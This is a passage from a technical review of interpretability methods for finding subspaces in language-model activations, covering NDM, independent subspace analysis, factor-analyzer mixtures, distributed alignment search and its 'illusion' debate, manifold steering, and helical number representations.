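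where ĥ_n^(s) holds the coordinates of vector n in group s after the rotation, and n\* is its nearest neighbour in that group. R has to be orthogonal because otherwise it could shorten every distance by shrinking the space.

On the network with 40 features, NDM started from six pairs of coordinates and ended with two groups of six coordinates, each depending on only one feature group. It also recovered four feature groups in 12 dimensions. In that case, the normalised mutual information was 0.55 and 0.49 for two pairs of subspaces that NDM then merged, and below 0.03 for all other pairs, so the merging threshold was easy to set. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64, the result was close to correct but not exact, because the optimisation of R got stuck before reaching the best solution.

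### Total correlation and independent subspace analysis

Short distances between neighbours indicate low entropy, because the points crowd into a small part of the space. The total correlation of several groups of coordinates is

C(X₁, …, X_S) = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

where H is the entropy. It is zero when the groups are independent, and for two groups it equals their mutual information. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole vector unchanged, so a rotation that lowers the sum of the separate entropies must lower the total correlation by the same amount. NDM therefore looks for groups of coordinates that are as independent as possible, whether or not the features really come in exclusive groups.

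Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic. The standard entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance to the neighbour. NDM uses the distance itself because taking the logarithm did not help in early experiments. The plain distance gives more weight to subspaces where the vectors are widely spread.

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is an earlier approach to the same underlying problem. Suppose several groups of people at a party talk about separate topics while microphones record mixtures of all the voices. Voices depend on each other within a conversation but not across conversations, and ISA tries to recover the conversations from the recordings. *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) applied a version of ISA to photographs. The length of the projection onto a learned subspace behaved like a complex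 cell in the visual cortex, which responds to a pattern without regard to its exact phase. *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (Póczos and Lőrincz, 2005) estimated the entropies from distances between neighbouring points, which makes its algorithm a direct forerunner of NDM.

The merging step also has a precedent. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved that for some kinds of data one can find independent subspaces by first finding single directions that are as independent as possible and then grouping them. The theorem covers any source whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, such as a uniform distribution on a circle. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'*, used this result to remove earlier methods' assumption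 that the dimensions of the subspaces are known.

ISA usually begins with whitening, a linear rescaling that gives the activations equal variance in every direction. After whitening, independent subspaces are perpendicular, whatever their original angles. NDM rotates the activations without whitening them, so if a network stored two independent features at an angle of 60 degrees, ISA could separate them but NDM could not.

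ISA also has a uniqueness theorem. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis calls a random vector irreducible if it contains no lower-dimensional independent component. He proved that any random vector with finite covariance splits into irreducible independent parts in only one way, apart from the order of the parts, the choice of axes inside each part, and any Gaussian portion. But the only exact split may be the trivial one, with the whole vector as a single part, and this is likely if a network stores far more features than it has dimensions. Researchers must then settle for groups that are as independent as possible, and Theis warns that such a division is not unique and depends on the algorithm. In GPT-2, different settings of NDM divided layer 4 into anywhere from 5 to 14 subspaces. Experiments on the model are therefore needed to justify any one partition.

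### Five tests on GPT-2

Huang and Hahn used two computations in GPT-2 that other researchers had already traced. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It does this by working out which name is repeated and avoiding it. In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits greater than 32. The earlier work had established what information each step passes on, and at which layer. This gave five tests, one for each piece of information:

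1. the previous token, at layer 4
2. the position of the repeated name, at layer 6
3. the same position, at the last token of the prompt at layer 8
4. the repeated name itself, at layer 8
5. the last two digits of the starting year, at layer 9

For each test, they replaced the component in one subspace with the component from a prompt that differed in that piece of information, and measured how much the output changed. They repeated this for every subspace. If the partition is good, one subspace should account for nearly all of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

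G = Σ_i Σ_j |Δ_i − Δ_j| / (2S · Σ_i Δ_i)

Here Δ_i is the effect of replacing subspace i, and S is the number of subspaces. G is 0 if all the effects are equal and (S − 1)/S, or 0.91 for 11 subspaces, if only one subspace has an effect. After looking at individual cases, Huang and Hahn judged a score above 0.6 satisfactory.

A partition with one huge subspace would score well just because of that subspace's size, so Huang and Hahn also computed G after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. They compared NDM with five other partitions. Four used the subspace sizes NDM found but chose the directions differently: the model's original coordinates, a random rotation, and principal components assigned in either order. For the fifth, they clustered the atoms of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues had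 done. They then added one cluster's main directions at a time, removing any overlap with earlier clusters, until the directions filled the space. The table shows each version of the score, averaged over the five tests.

| Partition | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
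| Principal components, highest variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Principal components, lowest variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Clusters of autoencoder atoms | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

NDM and the clustered atoms are practically tied on raw effects, and the clustered atoms do better on tests 3 and 4. NDM's lead comes from the corrected scores. The clusters seem to concentrate information partly by forming large subspaces, while NDM concentrates it in smaller ones. This is an advantage for NDM, but a narrower one than the overall averages suggest.

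In the clearest cases, one subspace had a much larger effect than any other. In test 1, one 64-dimensional subspace changed the gap between the model's scores for the two names by 3.60, and the next most important changed it by 0.03. In test 5, one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of correct years by 30 percentage points, and the next most important lowered it by 5.4 points.

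Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and reported the best on these same tests, so 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. The median was 0.63, and 22 of the 24 beat the best result from clustered atoms. The best settings gave only 0.61 with activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data. Huang and Hahn suspect the score was lower because OpenWebText is less diverse than the text they used for the main result.

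To see what a subspace encodes, they took a token's component in it and searched about 1.2 million others for components pointing in nearly the same direction. For the token "a" after "under", in a passage about software licences, the matches in one subspace all had "a" as the current token. In another, the previous token was always "under". In a third, the tokens were all near position 118 in their texts, and in a fourth, the texts were all about licences or permission. Each of these subspaces encoded the same kind of information for other tokens. However, five of the 11 subspaces at layer 4 encoded slightly different versions of the most recent few tokens, and two had no clear interpretation. At layer 9, four of the 13 subspaces had no clear interpretation.

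### Separating context from stored knowledge

Nobody had traced comparable computations in larger models, so Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B a prompt that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. It stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asked for the field. The models could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". Qwen copied the prompt's answer about 60% of the time.

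They then made two altered prompts for each of more than 500 prizewinners. One replaced both occurrences of the name with an invented one, so the model had no stored knowledge to use. The other replaced only the first occurrence, so the model could no longer connect the name to the false statement. When they replaced the component in one 256-dimensional subspace of Qwen with the component from the prompts with two invented names, the model always gave the answer from the context. Using the component from the prompts with one invented name instead left the rate of the stored answer unchanged. A 64-dimensional subspace mattered only for copying from context. Gemma also had subspaces that mainly affected either recall or copying. With the original coordinates, random rotations or principal components, a subspace that affected one usually affected the other as well.

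This is good evidence that NDM can separate two mechanisms that were not part of its training objective. It doesn't establish that either subspace contains the knowledge itself. Huang and Hahn point out that a subspace could instead carry the name the model uses to look up the fact, or a signal that the name has occurred before. They also tried several settings for each model and kept the best.

### Exclusive groups and irreducible features

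Huang and Hahn compare a feature group to what Engels and colleagues call an irreducible feature, because features depend on each other within a group and are independent across groups. The comparison is only partly right, because a group of mutually exclusive features, such as dog breeds, is a mixture and therefore reducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues.

In the toy network, each feature group has 20 directions in a five-dimensional subspace. For any four of these directions, the subspace contains another direction perpendicular to all of them. The coordinate along that direction is zero whenever one of the four features is active, which is a fifth of the time that the group is active. The subspace is therefore reducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues, even though NDM recovers it cleanly. It can still be irreducible by Theis's older definition, which NDM uses. That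 definition requires only that no part of the subspace be independent of the rest, and places no condition on mixtures.

The two notions serve different purposes. An NDM subspace acts like a variable in a program, which holds one of many possible values at a time. To change "the previous token is John" to "the previous token is Mary", a researcher replaces the activation's component in that subspace, and the same operation works for every other pair of tokens. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher would have to switch off the John atom and switch on the Mary atom, which requires knowing that the two exclude each other. The definition of Engels and colleagues is better suited to listing what a network represents. It would be odd to count "the previous token" as a single indivisible feature when it can take about 50,000 unrelated values, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

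NDM cannot distinguish a weekday circle from a one-hot code for dog breeds, because a token names only one day or one breed. Telling them apart would require examining the geometry inside the subspace, for example with the separability and mixture indices. NDM also addresses only one of the two ways a feature can be reducible. It rotates and divides the coordinates, which splits separable features, but splitting a mixture requires sorting the activation vectors themselves.

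### The cost of perpendicular subspaces

The dimensions of perpendicular subspaces must add up to d. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the 11 subspaces have between 32 and 128 dimensions each and together use all 768. Even if every subspace were a plane, only 384 would fit. The superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues allows far more than d features because their subspaces need only be nearly perpendicular. Huang and Hahn also allow for superposition, but only among the exclusive features inside a subspace.

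Toy experiments suggest when NDM works. When each group of features was inactive 75% of the time instead of 25%, the directions of the two groups were no longer perpendicular. When four groups had to fit into ten dimensions, the two groups with the rarer features shared dimensions. Every token has a position, a predecessor and usually a topic, so training should favor separate dimensions for each. Very few tokens name a weekday, so training would put little pressure on a network to reserve a plane for weekdays that is perpendicular to everything else. NDM is therefore probably better at finding information present in nearly every token than the rarely active circles found by clustering atoms.

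Huang and Hahn consider the partition too coarse. No subspace in GPT-2 can have fewer than 32 dimensions, because the groups start at that size and only merge. They expect models to also use much smaller subspaces for variables with few values, such as sentiment. Merging by mutual information can also join variables that a model might use separately. A city's country determines its continent, so they expected NDM to put the two in one subspace and chose not to test on such attributes. They also tried starting with the whole space and repeatedly splitting it, which would give a tree of coarser and finer subspaces. Early results were no better and took longer to compute.

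### Choosing one region or summing several

Shafran and colleagues divide the activation vectors instead of the coordinates. Their tool, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), dates from the 1990s. It assumes that each vector comes from one of K regions, and that a vector from region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the region's centre and the columns of W_k span a small subspace around it. The coordinates z follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotation freedom applies here as well, since only the span of the columns matters. The model never observes the region, so it uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability R_k(x) that x came from region k. Its reconstruction is the average over all regions, weighted by these probabilities:

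x̂ = Σ_k R_k(x) · (μ_k + W_k ẑ_k)

Here ẑ_k is the best estimate of the coordinates if the region is k.

Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million activation vectors from each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local dimensions per region. Even 1,000 regions have 10,000 local dimensions in total, more than twice the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream. This is possible because subspaces in different regions can overlap freely. Some regions were narrow, such as one centred on the token "National", whose local directions reflected the context in which the word appeared. Others were broad, such as one covering film genres. With more regions, more of them were narrow, although most in Llama stayed broad.

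An MFA models each activation vector as coming from one region, while superposition treats it as a sum of several features. Suppose a network represents one feature along the horizontal axis and another along the vertical axis, and a mixture has learned one region for each. An input with both features active gives the vector (2, 2). Both regions fit it equally well, so each has probability ½. The first reconstructs (2, 0) and the second (0, 2), and their average is (1, 1), half the true vector. The probabilities represent uncertainty about which one region produced the vector, so they cannot represent both features being present.

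This averaging caused most of the MFA's error in the synthetic test of Fel and colleagues, where every point was a sum of four shapes and the MFA scored only 0.38. They raised the score to 0.88 by keeping the MFA's learned subspaces, picking the few that fitted each point best, and solving for the coordinates in all of them at once, so that the contributions were added instead of averaged. The MFA had therefore learned mostly the right subspaces. Fel and colleagues call the additive version a heuristic because it abandons the assumption on which the mixture was trained. They suggest a factor model with several active regions per input as a better long-term solution.

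The table compares three ways of dividing the space and gives the largest published language-model example of each among those described in this section and the previous one.

| Method | Pieces that describe one activation vector | Combined dimensions of all pieces |
|---|---|---|
| NDM on Gemma 2 2B | all | 2,304 in a space of 2,304 |
| SASA on GPT-2 | 20 of 4,096 blocks | 24,576 in a space of 768 |
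| MFA on Llama 3.1 8B | one of 32,000 regions, in principle | 320,000 in a space of 4,096 |

The synthetic data were sums by construction, so the score of 0.38 is weak evidence of how well regions describe a language model. Shafran and colleagues provide evidence that regions can be useful in language models. On five of eight tasks, MFAs beat a strong method trained with labels at locating the part of an activation vector that carries a given piece of information. For steering the models' output, moving an activation vector towards a region's centre worked better in most settings than using autoencoder atoms, often by a factor of about two on their measure of coherence and relevance.

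Assigning each activation to a region can work well even if the activations are sums, because one region can cover a combination that occurs often. But there can be many combinations. A network that adds one of seven weekdays to one of 100 cities can produce 700 of them. Two blocks could describe them all, while an MFA needs either a region for each combination or enough local dimensions to capture one of the two features. Larger concepts also spread over several regions. Shafran and colleagues found that neighbouring regions often had related meanings and jointly covered a theme such as emotions. A researcher who wants the whole concept still has to work out which regions belong together, much as with the atoms of a sparse autoencoder.

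## Intervening on a subspace and what the result shows

Clustered atoms, trained blocks and NDM partitions are candidates for subspaces that a network uses. To test a candidate, researchers intervene on the subspace and check whether the output changes as predicted. A positive result can mislead, especially if the researcher chose the subspace because it gave that result.

### Swapping part of an activation between two runs

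An interchange intervention is another name for activation patching, and it can be limited to a subspace. Let h_b and h_s be the activation vectors that two inputs, a base and a source, produce at the same layer and token position. The experimenter repeats the base run with the vector

h = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Pᵀ turns the difference between the source and base vectors into coordinates in the subspace, and P turns those coordinates back into a vector. The result matches the source inside the subspace and the base in all directions perpendicular to it. Rotating the axes inside the subspace doesn't change the result, because PPᵀ stays the same.

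In an example on the weekday circle, the base run has Monday at (1.00, 0.00) and the source run has Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). A third coordinate, outside the plane, is 3 in the base run and 5 in the source run. Replacing the base run's coordinates in the plane with the source run's gives (−0.90, −0.43, 3), which changes the day to Friday and leaves the third coordinate unchanged.

The experimenter also needs a prediction of the output after the swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gets this prediction from a simple algorithm that might describe the network. The experimenter picks one variable in the algorithm, gives it the value it has for the source input, and computes the algorithm's answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network, after the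 swap, gives the same answer as the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory of when an algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network.

A small network from the 2023 paper shows why the choice of direction matters. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. For the base (0, 1) the hidden vector is (−0.34, 0.94), and for the source (1, 1) it is (0.60, 1.28). Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should make the answer true. Copying the first hidden value from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer stays false. Copying along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which represents the first input across both neurons, gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the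 answer becomes true.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions the variable should occupy.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs, and compute the algorithm's answer for each pair after the swap.
3. Start with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activation space. Rotate both activation vectors, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotate back.
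4. Adjust R by gradient descent to raise the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

Researchers have to set the number of dimensions by hand, usually by trying several. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number during training instead.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z) for four inputs. DAS found subspaces for the two inner equalities with an accuracy of 100%. They also adapted a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS again reached 100% for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But this subspace consisted of two separate representations, one for each word, while the equality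 subspaces did not split into representations of their inputs. A perfect score therefore shows only that a subspace contains enough information to determine the variable, not that the subspace is irreducible.

### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can succeed in a subspace that the network does not normally use. They built a network that copies its input x to its output. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Only the third value carries x to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

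If the base input is −1 and the source input is 1, the two hidden vectors differ by (2, 0, 2). This difference has a projection of 1.41 on the unit vector (0.71, 0.71, 0), the diagonal between the first two coordinates. Swapping along this diagonal therefore adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (1, 1, 0) to the base vector.

| Part copied from the source run | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
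| First coordinate | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Diagonal of the first two | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Plane of the first two | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third coordinate | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Copying activations along the diagonal changes the output exactly as copying the real signal does. This happens because copying along the diagonal transfers half of the inert coordinate's variation to the second coordinate, which the network never uses on its own. Copying the whole plane that contains the diagonal has no effect on the output.

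Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 when it completes a sentence with the name that is not repeated. Their base and source prompts differed in whether "Mary" or "John" came first. They trained one DAS direction on the hidden values of the MLP in layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) and another on the residual stream after that layer. The MLP computes 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output. The second column shows the percentage of the model's average preference for the correct name that the swap removed. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model favours the wrong name on average.

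| Part copied | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, the "unread" part of the direction is the part that three later name-copying components cannot read. The direction's effect hardly depends on this part, whereas most of the MLP direction's effect comes from its inert part. Swapping 100-dimensional subspaces of the MLP gave the same result, so a larger subspace doesn't remove the problem. Makelov and colleagues regard the residual stream as safer because everything that earlier layers compute for a token has to pass through it.

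### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. A network's activations vary along many directions, some of which later layers ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a good representation should avoid those directions. They apply the test to the third coordinate of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Removing the inert part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this new direction gives only 20% of the original effect, so by that test the third coordinate would also count as an illusion.

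This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length, but the projection formula requires a vector of length one. After rescaling, copying along (0, 0.4, 0.2) has the full effect, and the same is true of the diagonal, because both lose everything except the one direction that the output depends on. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since a rotation of the hidden layer turns the diagonal into the genuine direction. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with the residual stream, which are different parts of the network.

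Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. They take an accuracy of 4.2% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues answer that a single component rarely decides the output, and that three components with an effect of this size would change it reliably. In a separate experiment on stored facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues' criticism of this setup is fair, because such a direction only has to encode "give the source's answer" and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

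In their reply, Wu and colleagues agree that subspaces like the one in the MLP will be common, and they call the work extremely valuable. They think a confirmed case would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Atticus Geiger, the first author of the DAS paper, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the criticism, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a successful swap means. The MLP direction partly supports the claim that an experimenter can control the output through a subspace, but the −8% for the whole MLP is strong evidence against the claim that the network normally carries name position there.

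### Parts that do more than the whole

The MLP direction is one case of a general pattern. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from the fact that swapping a learned part of an activation vector often changes the output more than swapping the whole vector. Let Δ be the difference h_s − h_b and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activation vector. If the change is small enough to treat the network as linear, swapping the subspace P changes the output by wᵀPPᵀΔ. For perpendicular subspaces that together fill the space, these effects add up to wᵀΔ, the effect of swapping the whole vector. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, swapping the diagonal changes the output by +2, swapping the perpendicular diagonal (0.71, −0.71, 0) changes it by −2, and swapping the plane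 changes it by 0.

DAS tends to select such parts because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, always rewards a more confident answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, using film reviews to be completed with "terrible" or "great". Copying the last activation vector before the output had, by construction, the same effect as replacing the whole review. Copying only a single DAS direction in that vector had three times the effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of the whole vector, the excess mostly disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole vector at most of the places they tested, including some where the whole vector had no significant effect.

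This is good evidence that a large DAS effect reflects how the direction was trained. The same concern applies to the successful case in GPT-2, where swapping the residual-stream direction removed 140.7% of the model's preference and swapping the whole vector removed 123.6%. The direction can still be genuine, but the extra 17 points aren't evidence that it isolates name position more cleanly. Methods that find a subspace from activations alone, such as PCA or clustering atoms, don't have this bias because they don't use the effect of the swap.

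### What happens without the linear restriction

DAS looks only for linear subspaces. A more general method would replace the rotation with any invertible function of the activation vector, an alignment map, and swap coordinates after applying it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, the method fits almost anything. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

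- The possible inputs can be counted one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always give different activation vectors.
- At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task has some alignment map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The activation vector still identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, rearranging the activations so that every swap gives the required answer.

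In addition to proving the theorem, Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task of completing a sentence with the name that has not been repeated. With a flexible map, they aligned an algorithm for the task perfectly with untrained, randomly initialised models. They also aligned it, less closely, with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, the accuracy of the alignment rose during training roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end.

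On the task of comparing two equalities, none of the flexible maps exceeded about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first input to an inner variable. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map had low accuracy on the test sentences. The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that training will find one that generalises.

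Restricting the map to be linear makes a positive result informative, because a random network usually fails the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is true. Networks can store information in other ways. The small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, for example, distinguished positions by scale. Linear maps can also overfit. Sutter and colleagues found that some reached a higher accuracy than the network itself, so the map may have learned part of the task. A plane in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 2 × 4,094 = 8,188 free parameters, while there are only 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" with increments from one to seven. Even a perfect score doesn't single out one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) as showing that many algorithms can align with the same network.

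### Moving along the curve

An interchange intervention writes only values that the network produced on some other input. For weekdays, it can replace Monday's value with Friday's, but it can't show whether the whole circle matters or only the seven points on it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the curve itself by moving the activation vector gradually from one value to another.

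They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded the activation vector of the last token at layer 28, late in the network. They reduced the vectors to 64 principal components, averaged the ones with the same correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve s through the averages. The curve closes on itself for weekdays and months and stays open for letters and ages. They compared two paths between a start h₀ and an end h₁:

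- Linear steering: h(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁
- Manifold steering: h(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁), where u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two points along the curve

On the ideal weekday circle, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre and far from every day. The midpoint of the curved path lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. In the experiment, manifold steering moved the model's probability smoothly from each day to the next. Linear steering made it jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any single day.

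Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the outputs. Each point was the model's average probability distribution over the possible answers, with distances measured on the square roots of the probabilities. This gave three comparisons between the activation curve and the output curve. In each cell, the first number is for the curve and the second is for the straight line.

| Task | Match between distances in activations and outputs | Departure from normal outputs while steering | Match to the path that gives normal outputs |
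|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The first column is the correlation between distances along the output curve and distances in activation space, measured either along the activation curve or straight across. The second adds up how far the outputs stray from the output curve during steering, so lower is better. The third comes from the reverse experiment, in which Wurgaft and colleagues started from a straight path in activation space and adjusted it until the outputs followed the output curve. The adjusted path bent towards the activation curve, and its R² measures how closely it matched that curve. The second number is the R² of the straight path.

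The second column exaggerates the difference. Linear steering replaced the whole activation vector with an interpolated average, whereas manifold steering changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's vector. Some of the strange outputs under linear steering may come from losing the rest of that vector. The third column avoids this problem because both paths lie in the same 64 dimensions, so I consider it better evidence. All four tasks are easy cases, though, since the answer is the concept itself and the layer is late. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they did not manipulate intermediate steps of a computation, so the results concern how the model represents its answer, not how it adds.

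They extended the method to two coordinates with a task in which ordinary words stand for the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt is a random walk over the grid, and the model has to work out which words are neighbours. The activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one of its coordinates moved the model's predictions horizontally but not vertically. The two coordinates therefore seem to be separate for predicting the next word, although the sheet is curved.

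### Checks that make a subspace claim credible

Swapping a random subspace of the same size should have no effect, and neither should swapping one that represents a different concept. Dalili and Mahdavi ran both controls when they removed and added SASA blocks. It also helps to run the same search on a network that cannot do the task. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a strong effect alone shows very little in that part of the network.

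Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole activation vector next to the effect of copying each learned subspace. Copying a smaller subspace tests whether the learned one is irreducible. For example, copying only the first coordinate of Friday into Monday gives (−0.90, 0.00), exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday. If the network uses the plane as a unit, the model should then give similar probabilities to those two days, and it should answer Friday only when both coordinates are copied.

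Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. They found that DAS overfits when the training sentences contain few names. For weekdays, a fair test would be to train the plane on counterfactuals with some days and increments and test it on counterfactuals with others.

Inputs never put the activation vector at the centre of the circle or at twice its radius, but an experimenter can. If only the angle encodes the day, doubling the radius should leave the answer unchanged, and the centre should favour no day. These tests can fail for other reasons, however. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that interventions can produce activations unlike any the network normally produces, which may activate hidden pathways. Distance from the curve can also carry meaning. In Llama 3.1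 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues found that weekday questions with larger increments formed additional circles, stacked like a cylinder, on which the model was less certain of the answer.

A subspace is necessary if the network fails without it, and sufficient if the network still works when everything else is set to its average. Removing the SASA month block in Mistral 7B left about half of the probability of month names, so the block was only partly necessary. A plane can also be necessary for a calendar question but not sufficient, because the network needs the increment as well.

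A subspace can pass both tests even when a larger subspace containing it fails both. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, setting the diagonal's component to its average of 0 makes the output 0 for both inputs, so the diagonal looks necessary. Keeping only that component gives (−0.5, −0.5, 0) for the input −1 and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the input 1. The outputs are still −1 and 1, so the diagonal also looks sufficient. But the network works normally without the plane that contains the diagonal, and its output is always 0 with only that plane. The tests are therefore informative only if the experimenter repeats them on a larger part of the network that forms a natural unit, such as all the hidden values of an MLP.

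## Numbers as helices and how models add with them

The weekday circle repeats every seven steps. Whole numbers have several repeating patterns, such as odd and even alternating and the last digit repeating every ten numbers, but their size never repeats. Language models represent numbers with several circles for the repeating parts and a roughly straight line for size, and there is good evidence that they use the circles to add.

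### A formula for the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran GPT-J on 360 consecutive numbers and applied a Fourier transform to its residual stream after the first layer. The transform measures how strongly values repeat at each period, and it showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose almost in a straight line. They put both patterns into one formula for the activation vector of a number a:

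h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) consists of nine values: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix with nine columns, one direction in activation space for each value. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, in which a point moves around a circle and along a line as a grows. With four periods, the four circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalised helix. Researchers call the sine and cosine components Fourier features.

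The table shows what each component carries, with every circle drawn at radius one.

| Component | Angle per step of 1 | Distance between consecutive numbers | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 2.00 | odd or even |
| Period 5 | 72° | 1.18 | remainder after dividing by 5 |
| Period 10 | 36° | 0.62 | units digit |
| Period 100 | 3.6° | 0.06 | approximate size |
| Line | none | depends on its scale | size |

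The numbers 7, 17 and 27 all lie at 252 degrees on the period-10 circle, so this circle encodes the units digit but not the tens digit. The period-100 circle gives every number from 0 to 99 its own point, but neighbouring numbers are so close together that a little noise can confuse them. Circles with short periods keep neighbouring numbers farther apart. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods are generally larger, which partly offsets the crowding.

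For whole numbers a, sin(πa) is always zero, so the period-2 circle shrinks to two points on a line and the helix has a span dimension of eight instead of nine. Its intrinsic dimension is one because a determines every coordinate.

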